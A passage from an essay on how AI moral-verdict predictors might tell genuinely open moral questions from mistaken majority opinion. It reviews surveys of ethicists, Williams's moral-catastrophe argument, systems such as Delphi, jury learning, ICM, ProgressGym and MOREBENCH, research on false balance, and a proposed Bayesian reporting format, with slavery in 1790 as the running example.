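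These majorities deserve some weight, but less than the counts suggest. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one in both surveys, so much of the agreement may reflect a shared political outlook rather than independent judgment. Boespflug replies that conservative respondents often departed from conservative positions. In the first survey, 55% of them thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. But only 10% called themselves pro-choice and only 22% thought euthanasia permissible, so politics did predict answers to some of the most disputed questions. The second survey adds little, because most of its percentages for conservatives are multiples of 25, as they would be if only four conservatives had answered.

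It is also hard to tell why ethicists are more likely than other professors to think eating meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. According to Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, almost 60% of the ethicists thought eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45% of the other philosophers and 19.6% of the other professors. The groups' eating habits differed less. Self-interest is unlikely to explain the views of ethicists who eat meat and think it wrong, since they are condemning their own behavior. In a later study that Sneddon (2020) describes, 24% of ethicists reported eating meat at their last meal, compared with about 40% of the other groups. Studying ethics may have persuaded ethicists that eating meat is wrong,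 or people who already worried about animals may have been more likely to become ethicists.

Philosophers disagree about how far to trust their own moral verdicts. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries. According to Ethical Psychology, about 88% thought philosophers are better at analysing moral questions, but respondents were divided over whether philosophers also reach better judgments. Mintz-Woo (2025) argues in *How moral philosophers can help society* that philosophers can help people make more informed choices even if those people still disagree. An 80% majority among specialists is therefore good evidence that the arguments are not evenly balanced, and a reason to doubt a predictor that calls the question open because the public is split. It is much weaker evidence that the minority is wrong, especially if the majority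 relies on factual claims outside philosophers' expertise, as educated supporters of eugenics did.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

A widely shared moral view can also be wrong. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that every society is probably committing some serious wrong that it doesn't recognise. One of his reasons is that nearly every past society had moral blind spots, and people today are in much the same position to detect their own. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. Williams accepts that some generation might eventually get everything right, but he expects that its parents would have got nearly everything right. He doubts that his own generation qualifies, because his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

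His other reason is mathematical. Suppose that someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning many people or giving little to the world's poor, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgments are independent, her confidence that none of them is mistaken should be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

She should therefore put the chance that at least one practice is catastrophic at 54%. The result depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If the 15 judgments are either all right or all wrong, the chance is only 5%. If no two could be wrong at once, it is 15 × 5%, or 75%. Williams thinks his figures are conservative because many possible mistakes exclude each other. For example, society might punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but not both in the same case.

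Williams acknowledges that a person who rejects moral realism can avoid the conclusion. For a realist, it applies to questions everyone agrees on as well as those that divide people. A predictor that outputs "it's okay" for 15 practices with unanimous labels may well be wrong about one of them. But the odds are still 19 to 1 in favour of each verdict, so the argument gives no reason to relabel any particular practice as open. *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about the paper, describes factory farming as a catastrophe already under way. That claim needs its own argument, because Williams's reasoning applies equally to wrongs nobody has thought of.

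### The cost of a premature verdict

Condemning any practice that could be seriously wrong is sometimes safe for an individual. Someone who is unsure about meat can eat lentils instead, and she probably does nothing wrong. But Williams points out that many questions have no safe answer. A country that fights too few wars may abandon people to tyrants, and one that fights too many kills people without justification. If a predictor wrongly outputs "it's wrong" for euthanasia, patients who follow it may suffer for months for no good reason. If it wrongly outputs "it's okay", doctors may kill people they should have protected.

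Even a cautious verdict can do great harm. Williams estimates that about a million American women a year become pregnant by accident and choose to raise the child, often sacrificing their education or career. He thinks that if their culture wrongly taught them that they must, it shares responsibility for disrupting their plans. A premature verdict can also discourage the research that would correct it. If everyone accepted that fish feel nothing, few people would fund a study of whether trout suffer as they suffocate.

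The damage lasts longer when a verdict is hard to reverse. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject, but the states did not ratify it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong. He criticises national prohibition for a similar reason. Writing the ban on alcohol into the Constitution made it harder for later legislators, who had seen the results, to change course. He recommends laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

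Williams also proposes large sacrifices to speed up moral and scientific progress, possibly including less privacy and more austere lives. He concedes that these measures might be mistakes that a later generation has to undo.

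## Methods for building the distinction into a model

A moral verdict predictor may have to answer thousands of questions a day, so it can't rely on the kind of research a historian can spend months on to learn how people formed their opinions about one practice. Its designers would need to turn the five tests for disagreement that ought to be resolved, and the signs that a question is open, into a procedure a computer can run. Nobody seems to have built a complete system, but researchers have built several possible parts.

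The philosopher Pamela Robinson, in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three ways designers can handle moral disagreement. In a moral solution, they apply a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignore who disagrees with whom. In a compromise solution, they take the disagreement as input and look for a middle way, for example by using certain voting rules. In an epistemic solution, they treat the details of the disagreement as evidence about which answer is correct.

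In London in 1790, a moral solution might have applied the principle that nobody may own another person, which condemns slavery whatever Londoners thought. A compromise solution might have recommended ending the slave trade gradually, as the House of Commons voted to do in 1792. An epistemic solution would have asked why so many people who had invested in sugar approved of slavery, and perhaps given their opinions less weight. The principle may be mistaken, the compromise may prolong a serious injustice, and the evidence may mislead. Robinson argues that designers should choose among the solutions by comparing these moral risks.

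A compromise can help people live with a disagreement, but it doesn't show whether their question has an answer. A designer who wants to tell an open question from a mistaken majority therefore needs principles, evidence or both.

### Separate models of the people asked

A predictor that outputs only a label share doesn't show who disagrees with whom. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) kept each annotator's labels separate. Their model converts a text into a single numerical representation, then uses a separate output layer to predict each annotator's label. A designer can then take the majority of the predictions or measure their spread. On seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotion, the model performed at least as well as one trained on majority labels. The spread also matched real disagreement more closely than traditional uncertainty estimates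 did.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose predictions count. The user specifies a jury, such as 12 people, six of them women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would label the text, and outputs the jury's verdict. In a field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifications.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) focused on the people a text targets, who may be only a small fraction of the annotators. Their model takes a possibly offensive text, along with annotators' demographic details and survey answers, and predicts which group the text targets and how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual annotators' ratings and 33% better at predicting how much their ratings would vary.

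All three systems deal mainly with offensive or emotional language, where the annotators have some authority. If a joke about deaf people offends most deaf people, that comes close to settling whether it is offensive to them. The opinions of the people a practice affects may be the best evidence available of whether it is wrong, but they don't settle the question in the same way.

Suppose, as in the earlier guesses, that 45% of free Londoners and 95% of enslaved people would have called slavery wrong. On average, 45% of a jury of 12 free Londoners would call it wrong. Replacing six of them with enslaved people would raise the figure to 70%, while a jury of 12 sugar merchants might include nobody who called it wrong. Jury learning could therefore have produced a verdict against slavery in 1790, but only if the person choosing the jury already thought that enslaved people's opinions should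 count.

Even with a well-chosen jury, the model would have lacked data, because nobody had collected enslaved people's labels. A model can't reliably predict the verdicts of people unlike anyone in its training data. If designers had trained it only on free Londoners' labels and then used it to predict an enslaved juror's verdict, it would have extrapolated from free people's opinions.

### Principles added to learned judgments

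Jiang and colleagues wanted to use principles to correct the prejudices that Delphi learned from crowdworkers. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgments, and he later argued that principles of justice must sometimes overrule widely held beliefs.

For their human-rights test, the team combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to get 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall, about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

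Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their biases. The original wording is also ambiguous, since a statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country could describe what the law allows or what they are owed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reuses the test and lists its statements, including one about slavery that shows the problem more clearly. Its original wording is that members of a group "are held in slavery or servitude", and the expected response is to disagree. A predictor in 1790 that agreed with this about Africans would have been factually correct. Only the alternative wording, that they "should not be held in slavery", is a moral claim.

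A low average error rate can also hide a terrible verdict. The groups that Alizadeh and colleagues list include Black people, African Americans, Africans, people from Africa and dark-skinned people. A model that approved of enslaving these five groups and got everything else right would fail only 5 of the 8,094 statements, an error rate of 0.06%, which is lower than that of any version of Delphi.

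To build Delphi+, an improved version, the team selected 78,131 queries that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Adding these answers to the training data reduced the error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. The designers' values affected which questions they asked, but annotators still supplied the answers. If designers had followed the same procedure in 1790, they would have asked Londoners more questions about slavery, and the answers would still have been divided.

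A third version, the hybrid, applies principles directly. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

1. It splits the description into parts, "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and generates paraphrases of the whole.
2. It collects Delphi's judgments of the whole, the parts and the paraphrases.
3. It applies rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill". Another language model infers consequences that the description leaves out.
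4. It marks the pairs of judgments that conflict.
5. It chooses which judgments to keep and takes a majority vote among them.

The choice in step 5 is an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the system keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the weight of that judgment. For each conflicting pair, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the system drops at least one of the two, and 0 if it keeps both. The system maximises

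Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ,

so it gains by keeping weighty judgments and by resolving conflicts. Delphi's judgments of the whole description and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1.

Delphi classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, and the hybrid changed this to negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged queries, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank examples.

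Suppose a hybrid built in 1790 had learned two judgments that slave-owning is acceptable, each describing it differently. Two of its rules, against causing pain and against depriving people of freedom, imply that slave-owning is wrong. Each judgment conflicts with each rule, making four conflicting pairs. Keeping only the learned judgments scores 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, keeping only the rules scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and keeping everything scores 8. The system would therefore discard the rules and approve of slave-owning. It would take seven such rules to outweigh the two learned judgments.

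A designer could give Gert's rules more weight, but Jiang and colleagues chose the weights by testing them on development data for which crowdworkers had supplied the correct answers. Used in London in 1790, the same method would have favoured the weights that best reproduced Londoners' opinions. The rules also include obeying the law, and colonial law allowed slavery and punished people who tried to escape it.

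The team don't endorse Gert's list and note that designers could use other rules. If a designer in 1790 had included an absolute rule against owning people, the system would have condemned slavery at once. But abolitionists would still have had to defend that rule against people who rejected it, and programming it into a machine would not have given them another argument for it.

### Coherence without human labels

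Alizadeh and colleagues tested a method that needs no human labels, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and a pretrained language model that nobody has yet trained to act as an assistant. It then looks for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. If xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label, the score of a complete set of labels is

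α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − the number of contradictions,

where α sets the relative importance of the two terms. The first term measures how well the model could predict each label after seeing all the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true.

There are too many combinations to check, so the algorithm starts by labelling a few claims at random. It then repeatedly labels or relabels a claim, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. Researchers can then train the model on the resulting labels.

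The team tried ICM on four open-weight models. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, its labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time, and models trained on them performed about as well as models trained on human labels. ICM raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday moral cases from ETHICS, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. On the human-rights test, the average error rate was 4.1% with ICM, compared with about 12% for the pretrained models alone and 10% for their chatbot versions. Delphi's error rate was lower, at 1.3%, but Delphi had learned from human labels.

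Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities. A more cautious interpretation is that the models have learned what people usually say about such cases, and that ICM makes this easier to extract. The correct answers were themselves mostly crowdworkers' judgments, and ETHICS excludes ambiguous cases, so the results provide little evidence of how ICM would handle questions on which people disagree.

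ICM might well settle on one side's labels. Suppose a model of 1790 has to label ten claims about slavery. A planter's labels all follow from the idea that Africans are property, and an abolitionist's all follow from the idea that they are persons. If the model can predict each label with a probability of 0.9 from the other nine, either set scores 10 × log 0.9, or about −1.1, with natural logarithms and α set to 1. The labels of a moderate who wants to ban the trade but keep slavery would be harder to predict, and at a probability of 0.6 each they would score about −5.1. ICM would therefore choose either extreme's labels over the moderate's.

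Small differences in the training text could determine which extreme won. If the model predicted the planter's labels slightly better, with a probability of 0.92, they would score −0.8 and beat the abolitionist's. A coherent body of prejudice can therefore pass this test, and the resulting labels would show no sign that anyone had disagreed.

ICM also works only if the concept researchers want is already salient in the pretrained model. In a model trained on the books and newspapers of 1790, "what respectable people approve of" might be more salient than "what is right". Alizadeh and colleagues cite an argument by Farquhar and colleagues (2023) that methods based only on consistency often pick out the wrong feature because many features are consistent. ICM adds predictability to address this, but respectability might be just as predictable as rightness.

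A wider range of claims might help. If the list included the Turks' kidnapping of English sailors, which the planters condemned, their exception for Africans would be harder to predict from their other labels. But a more consistent defender of slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, might still pass.

### Predicting how values will change

Since past majorities have been wrong, a designer might try to predict what people will think later. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test methods for doing this. It contains text from 1221 to 2022 and, for each of the nine centuries, a smaller and a larger model that stand in for the people of that time. The team measured each model's values with 5,104 questions and turned the answers into a list of 19 numbers. They scored the similarity of two models by how closely their lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, with a maximum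 score of 1.

The framework has three tasks. In the "follow" task, an AI model receives the preferences of each century in turn and has to match them as they change. The "predict" task rewards it for being close to the values of later centuries as well. In the "coevolve" task, the AI model also influences the simulated people, and the score depends on how close their values come to those of later centuries.

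Qiu and colleagues compared lifelong algorithms, which train the AI model on the current century's preferences, with extrapolative algorithms, which train it on a forecast that continues the past trend. For example, if support for a view rose from 20% to 40%, a straight-line forecast would put it at 60% next. The table gives results for versions that build on the previous century's AI model and use direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on choices between pairs of answers.

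| Algorithm | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

On the "predict" task, the algorithm that made no forecast did best. Second-order extrapolation, which also accounts for changes in the trend, helped only on "coevolve". With another training method, it also beat the lifelong algorithms on the first two tasks. The team describe the results as exploratory and used only the smaller models in the experiments.

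The historical models are also imperfect substitutes for people of the past. They all began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and another modern model cleaned up the old documents and put them into modern English. If the eighteenth-century model condemned slavery, it might be because of something left over from Llama 3's training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. A step of a century is also too long for many disputes, since Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire less than 50 years after its mass petitions began.

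Even a perfect forecast would not show that the predicted change was an improvement. A correct forecast in 1900 of what educated Americans would think in 1927 would have included support for compulsory sterilisation. Qiu and colleagues intend *ProgressGym* to make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but its "predict" and "coevolve" scores, which they call measures of progress, give more weight to later centuries, which implies that later values are better.

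A designer who extrapolated opinion on slavery would have reached different verdicts depending on whose opinions they used. British petitions against the slave trade multiplied between 1788 and 1792, so a forecast based on them would have pointed towards abolition. White Southerners probably became more willing to defend slavery between 1800 and 1850, so extrapolating their opinions would have favoured keeping it.

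A forecast can also influence what it predicts. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues later examined the feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs and then reinforce them. In GPT usage data, they found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. If users saw a forecast that opinion was moving towards a verdict, some might adopt the verdict for that reason, and later surveys would seem to confirm the forecast.

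*ProgressGym* also recognises that extrapolation may extend only the moral ideas people already have, and suggests that AI systems could instead help with moral reasoning.

### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (2025) is a benchmark for moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend cooked to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify a relevant consideration, explain a trade-off or avoid harmful advice. Each has a weight from −3, for a critical fault, to +3, for something critically important. A language model checks the reasoning against each criterion, and the score rises with the weight of the merits it finds and falls with the weight of the faults.

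The team tested whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and other experts wrote equally good arguments for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce. With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a small bias, and opposite biases on different dilemmas could have cancelled out.

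This neutrality suits the dilemmas the team set out to collect, which have more than one defensible answer. It also means a high score is not a reason to accept a conclusion. A planter defending slavery might have scored as well as an abolitionist if he had identified the relevant considerations, explained his trade-offs and written clearly.

The criteria also depend on when people write them. *MOREBENCH* includes criteria against advice that is illegal or harmful. From 1793, federal law in the United States penalised anyone who hid a person escaping from slavery, so a model that advised a family in Philadelphia to hide someone might have lost marks under a rubric written at that time.

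A designer could still use this kind of scoring to compare the best arguments on each side. If the strongest arguments for two answers keep scoring about equally, that is some evidence that the question is open. If the best case for one answer always depends on a false claim or ignores the people that answer would harm, that is evidence that the question is not open. The experts who write the criteria should come from both sides and agree on the criteria before they see the arguments.

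Language models are not yet dependable enough to do this alone. The 14 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, met between 72% and 86% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 27% to 65% of those for weighing considerations logically. Current models may do better. Some smaller models outscored larger ones from the same developer, possibly because they wrote out more steps, so the scores may partly reflect length.

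### A procedure that combines the parts

These methods fail in different ways, so a designer could use each to check the others. One possible procedure has five steps:

1. Record who gave each verdict, what stake they have in the practice and what reasons they give. Model the groups separately, list the affected people whom nobody asked, and look for their testimony.
2. Add missing details to the description, correct factual errors and ask again. If the split disappears, make the verdict depend on the facts.
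3. Search for principles that both sides accept in other cases. Use a coherence search to find verdicts that conflict with them, and have people check whether a relevant difference justifies each exception.
4. Write the best case for each answer, including the answer that there is no single correct verdict, and have experts from every side score the reasoning.
5. Use the findings to update three credences: that the practice is wrong, that it is not wrong, and that the question is indeterminate.

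The last step can use Bayes' theorem. Suppose that a designer starts with a credence of 0.4 that a practice is wrong, and credences of 0.4 and 0.2 in the other two hypotheses. In step 1, she finds that most people who benefit from the practice approve of it, while most others condemn it. She gives this finding a probability of 0.6 if the practice is wrong and 0.2 on each of the other hypotheses. She multiplies each credence by the matching probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. In step 4, she finds that the best defence of the practice depends on a false factual claim. If she gives that finding probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three hypotheses, her credences become 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03.

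Other questions with the same label share can produce different credences. For a borderline prison sentence, the designer might find that opinion changes smoothly with the length of the sentence and that nobody has a stake in the answer. If she considers those findings six times as likely when the question is indeterminate as on either other hypothesis, the credences become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For the suffocating trout, she may find nothing that favours either answer, and the first two credences would stay equal. Treating indeterminacy as a separate hypothesis lets her distinguish a question whose answer is unknown from one that has no single answer, which she can't do from a label share of 50% alone.

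The procedure is an epistemic solution in Robinson's sense, but it relies on moral assumptions about who counts as affected and which differences are relevant. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, it assumes that moral questions can have correct answers. The probabilities also have to be justified, and multiplying them assumes that the findings are independent given the answer. They might not be, since the same financial interest could explain both the beneficiaries' approval and their false claim.

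Much of the evidence the procedure needs already existed in London in 1790. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography there in 1789, and Thomas Clarkson was collecting ships' muster rolls. A designer who used this evidence would probably have been highly confident that slavery was wrong, but one who treated Equiano as an interested party and Robert Norris as an expert might not have been.

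### Testing the procedure on past disputes

Designers could test the procedure on disputes that later generations consider settled. They would choose a date, such as 1790 for slavery or 1909 for women's right to vote, run the procedure using only evidence that existed then, and compare its credences with what people now believe. The set should also include questions that are still open and movements that later generations rejected, such as compulsory sterilisation in 1927 and national prohibition in 1919. Without the rejected movements, a system could do well by endorsing every reform.

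Suppose people now favour the more liberal side in 18 of 20 past disputes. The rule "always choose the more liberal side" would score 90% without using any evidence. It would also never classify a question as open, and this would not lower its score.

Knowing how the disputes ended also makes the test easier to pass. A designer who knows that the planters were wrong can keep adjusting the weight given to self-interest until the system condemns slavery. Even a procedure no better than tossing a coin would be right about at least 8 of 10 past disputes 5.5% of the time. If the designer tries five such procedures independently and publishes the best, the chance of a result that good rises to about 25%. She should therefore finalize the procedure first, and then ask someone else to choose the test cases.

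Almost any current language model has been trained on text saying that slavery was wrong, so it can recognise the case and repeat the accepted verdict. Training a model only on old text reduces this problem, but some modern information may remain. Designers could also disguise a case by moving it to an invented country and changing the names and products, although a model might still recognise slavery from the description. The experts who write the criteria also know the outcome, and may include considerations that seem obvious only in hindsight.

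The main problem with testing on past disputes is that the answer key is present opinion. A procedure that matches it on every dispute may have learned to find moral truth or only to identify what people now believe, and its score can't show which. If people today share a moral error, the test would penalise a procedure for detecting it.

Designers can test some parts of the procedure without knowing which moral verdicts are correct, by creating disagreements whose cause they know. They could take a case on which people agree, remove an important detail, and check whether the procedure traces the resulting split to the missing detail. They could also randomly choose half of a group to receive the larger share of a sum of money, ask everyone in the group whether the division is fair, and check whether the procedure detects the effect of self-interest.

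To test the complete procedure, designers could publish the system's credences about present disputes and wait for the outcomes, as Strimling and colleagues did with their forecasts of American opinion. Because the outcomes would not yet be known, designers could not adjust the system to fit them. But the results could take decades, and even if people came to agree with the system's verdicts, someone would still have to ask whether they had good reasons for agreeing.

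## What the predictor should report and what readers conclude from it

Even if a procedure passed all these tests, readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from the wording of its findings. Psychologists have studied how people respond to reports of disagreement, but mostly with examples from economics, films and family quarrels rather than slavery.

### How two opposing comments change what readers see

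The best-known criticism of false balance comes from research on journalism. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff argued that leading American newspapers had misrepresented climate science by giving roughly equal attention to the scientists who attributed global warming to human activity and the few people who disputed it. A reporter could follow professional norms by quoting one person from each side and still mislead readers.

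*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether exact figures would prevent this. In one study, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% rejected this. The panel was divided on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

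On the statements that most economists accepted, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. All the participants could see the percentages, and Koehler had told them that he would show one comment from each side.

He got similar results in three experiments with films. Participants estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films from the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. When they also saw an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, they distinguished acclaimed films from mediocre ones slightly less sharply. In the first experiment, the average estimate for acclaimed films fell from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100, while the average for mediocre films was about 54 with or without the excerpts. The effect was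 larger when participants had to rate each excerpt first, so quotations might have more influence in a news story, where they attract more attention than a percentage.

A predictor could have the same effect if it reported that 99 people in 100 condemn slavery and then quoted one person from each side. But Koehler measured what participants thought the experts believed, which is only the first step in deciding what the answer is.

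### From agreement to the existence of an answer

In *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?*, Goodwin and Darley (2012) found that people regarded a moral belief as more objective when they thought more people shared it, and that changing the perceived level of agreement changed how objective the belief seemed. According to *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, participants in this and later experiments were more likely to treat a moral claim as universally true if they learned that the vast majority agreed about it than if they learned that a bare majority did. A reader who reasons this way could see that 55 Londoners in 100 accepted slavery and conclude that the question had no single answer.

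Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* that agreement can be evidence that a claim is universally true. But a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell whether people agree because they found the answer.

Pölzler and Wright (2019) explain in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* that it is also hard to measure what people believe about moral objectivity. In an influential 2008 study, Goodwin and Darley told participants that someone had disagreed with them about a moral statement and asked what they made of the disagreement. Participants who said they might be mistaken themselves were classified as subjectivists. But a person who thinks she might be mistaken assumes there is a correct answer. This scoring confuses an unknown answer with no answer, much as a predictor does when it uses "open" for both.

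Readers' conclusions probably depend on the issue. *Folk Moral Objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) proposes that when people see a harmful act as unjust, they think only the person who condemns it is right. If so, readers today would be unlikely to infer from a 1790 poll that slavery was an open question. They would be more likely to make this mistake about a practice whose injustice they had not yet recognised.

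Other readers may think that opinion helps determine the answer. In the *Anti-Realist Pluralism* survey, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture. People with this view might see a label share as part of what makes a verdict correct.

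### What a division does to a reader's own verdict

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people change their moral judgments when they learn how others voted but not why. Its dataset, MORALMOMENTS, contains 135 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole and 54,827 verdicts from the forum's users. The team used a language model to classify how certain each commenter sounded.

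Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Depending on their group, they then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, how many on each side sounded certain, both, or neither, and judged each dilemma again. Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident.

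| What participants saw | Judgments weakened | Judgments strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How opinion divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The last column leaves out judgments that participants already held with the highest confidence. Among participants who saw only how opinion divided, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9% in the majority. Among those who saw only how certain each side sounded, 18.5% of judgments weakened when the other side sounded more certain, compared with 5.3% when the participant's own side sounded at least as certain.

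Chen and colleagues stress that none of this shows the revised judgments were better. An abolitionist in the London sample of 1790 would have been in the minority, and a chart of her neighbours' opinions might have made her less sure that slavery was wrong without giving her any argument for slavery. Confident planters might have had a similar effect. The experiment covered only immediate reactions to everyday quarrels, so the effect on a long-held conviction about slavery could be much smaller.

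### What carries over from factual to moral questions

None of these experiments tested a predictor that outputs "this is an open question", so we don't know how often readers would take that to mean "there is no answer". But together they make the mistake plausible, because they show that people can misjudge how opinion is divided even when they can see the figures, treat agreement as a sign that an answer exists, and become less sure of their own verdict when they learn they are in the minority.

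Koehler discusses a remedy called weight-of-evidence reporting, in which journalists present both sides and explain which one most experts support. This works directly for the factual parts of a moral dispute. A report on the slave trade could state that ships' muster rolls contradicted the claim that the trade was good for sailors, whatever share of Londoners believed it.

Reporting expert opinion doesn't work as well for the moral part of a question, because moral experts are harder to identify than climate scientists. In 1790 a panel of bishops and judges might have defended slavery. A predictor therefore has to report how strong the reasons are, which is harder to establish than how opinion is distributed, and easier to dispute.

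### A report with separate entries

A predictor could keep opinion and answer apart by giving each its own entry:

1. Who was asked, when, and which affected people were left out.
2. How the respondents divided.
3. What probably explains the division.
4. The credence in each answer, with the main reasons for it.
5. The credence that the question is indeterminate.

The table shows the completed report for four cases. The credences and opinion figures are invented for illustration, except the opinion figures for meat-eating, which come from the PhilPapers survey of philosophers.

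| Entry | Slavery, 1790 | Slavery, today | Eating meat | Which of two drowning strangers to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was asked | 100 free Londoners, but nobody enslaved in the colonies | 100 British adults | Philosophers in 2020; animals can't answer | 100 adults, with only two options |
| Division | 45 wrong, 55 not wrong | 99 wrong, 1 not wrong | 48% permissible, up to 45% impermissible | 50 for the left, 50 for the right |
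| Explanation | Profits from slavery and false reports about it | Wide knowledge of what slavery was like, and schooling | Different views of animals' moral status; habit; an ambiguous question | No option for "either" |
| Credence in each answer | Wrong 0.95, not wrong 0.04 | Wrong 0.99, not wrong 0.005 | Factory-farmed: wrong 0.70, not wrong 0.22. Painlessly killed: wrong 0.40, not wrong 0.45 | May save either 0.97, must save the left 0.01, must save the right 0.01 |
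| Main reason | Enslaved people had the same claim to freedom as their owners | The same, and emancipation refuted predictions of disaster | Great suffering for a small benefit, if animals' suffering counts for enough | Equal need and an equal chance of rescue |
| Credence that the question is indeterminate | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.08 if factory-farmed, 0.15 if painlessly killed | 0.01 |
| Short version | Very probably wrong, though most of those asked disagreed | Wrong | Probably wrong from factory farms; otherwise uncertain | Either is permissible |

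The 40% to 60% rule would label three of these cases "contested". The report gives each of the three a different short version, and only the one for meat-eating mentions uncertainty. Between the two slavery columns, the label share rises by 54 percentage points and the credence by only four. The credence rises because the 1790 column uses only evidence available in 1790, before the results of emancipation were known. A designer should therefore state the date of the evidence as well as the date of the poll.

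The credences assume that moral claims can be correct. An error theorist would reject that assumption for every column and could use only the first three entries. Designers could estimate the credences with the five-step procedure, but they should publish ranges if experts who follow it separately get different numbers. If one group estimates 0.4 for painlessly killed animals and another estimates 0.8, a single figure of 0.6 would hide their disagreement.

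Koehler found that showing the percentages before the comments instead of after them made no difference, so putting the numbers first in the report is unlikely to prevent false balance. The order of the comments affected the answers to one question, in which participants rated the case for basing policy on the experts' opinion at 3.25 out of 5 when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the opposing one did. Explaining the reasons behind the credence is probably safer than quoting one supporter and one opponent.

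### Whether a predictor should only predict

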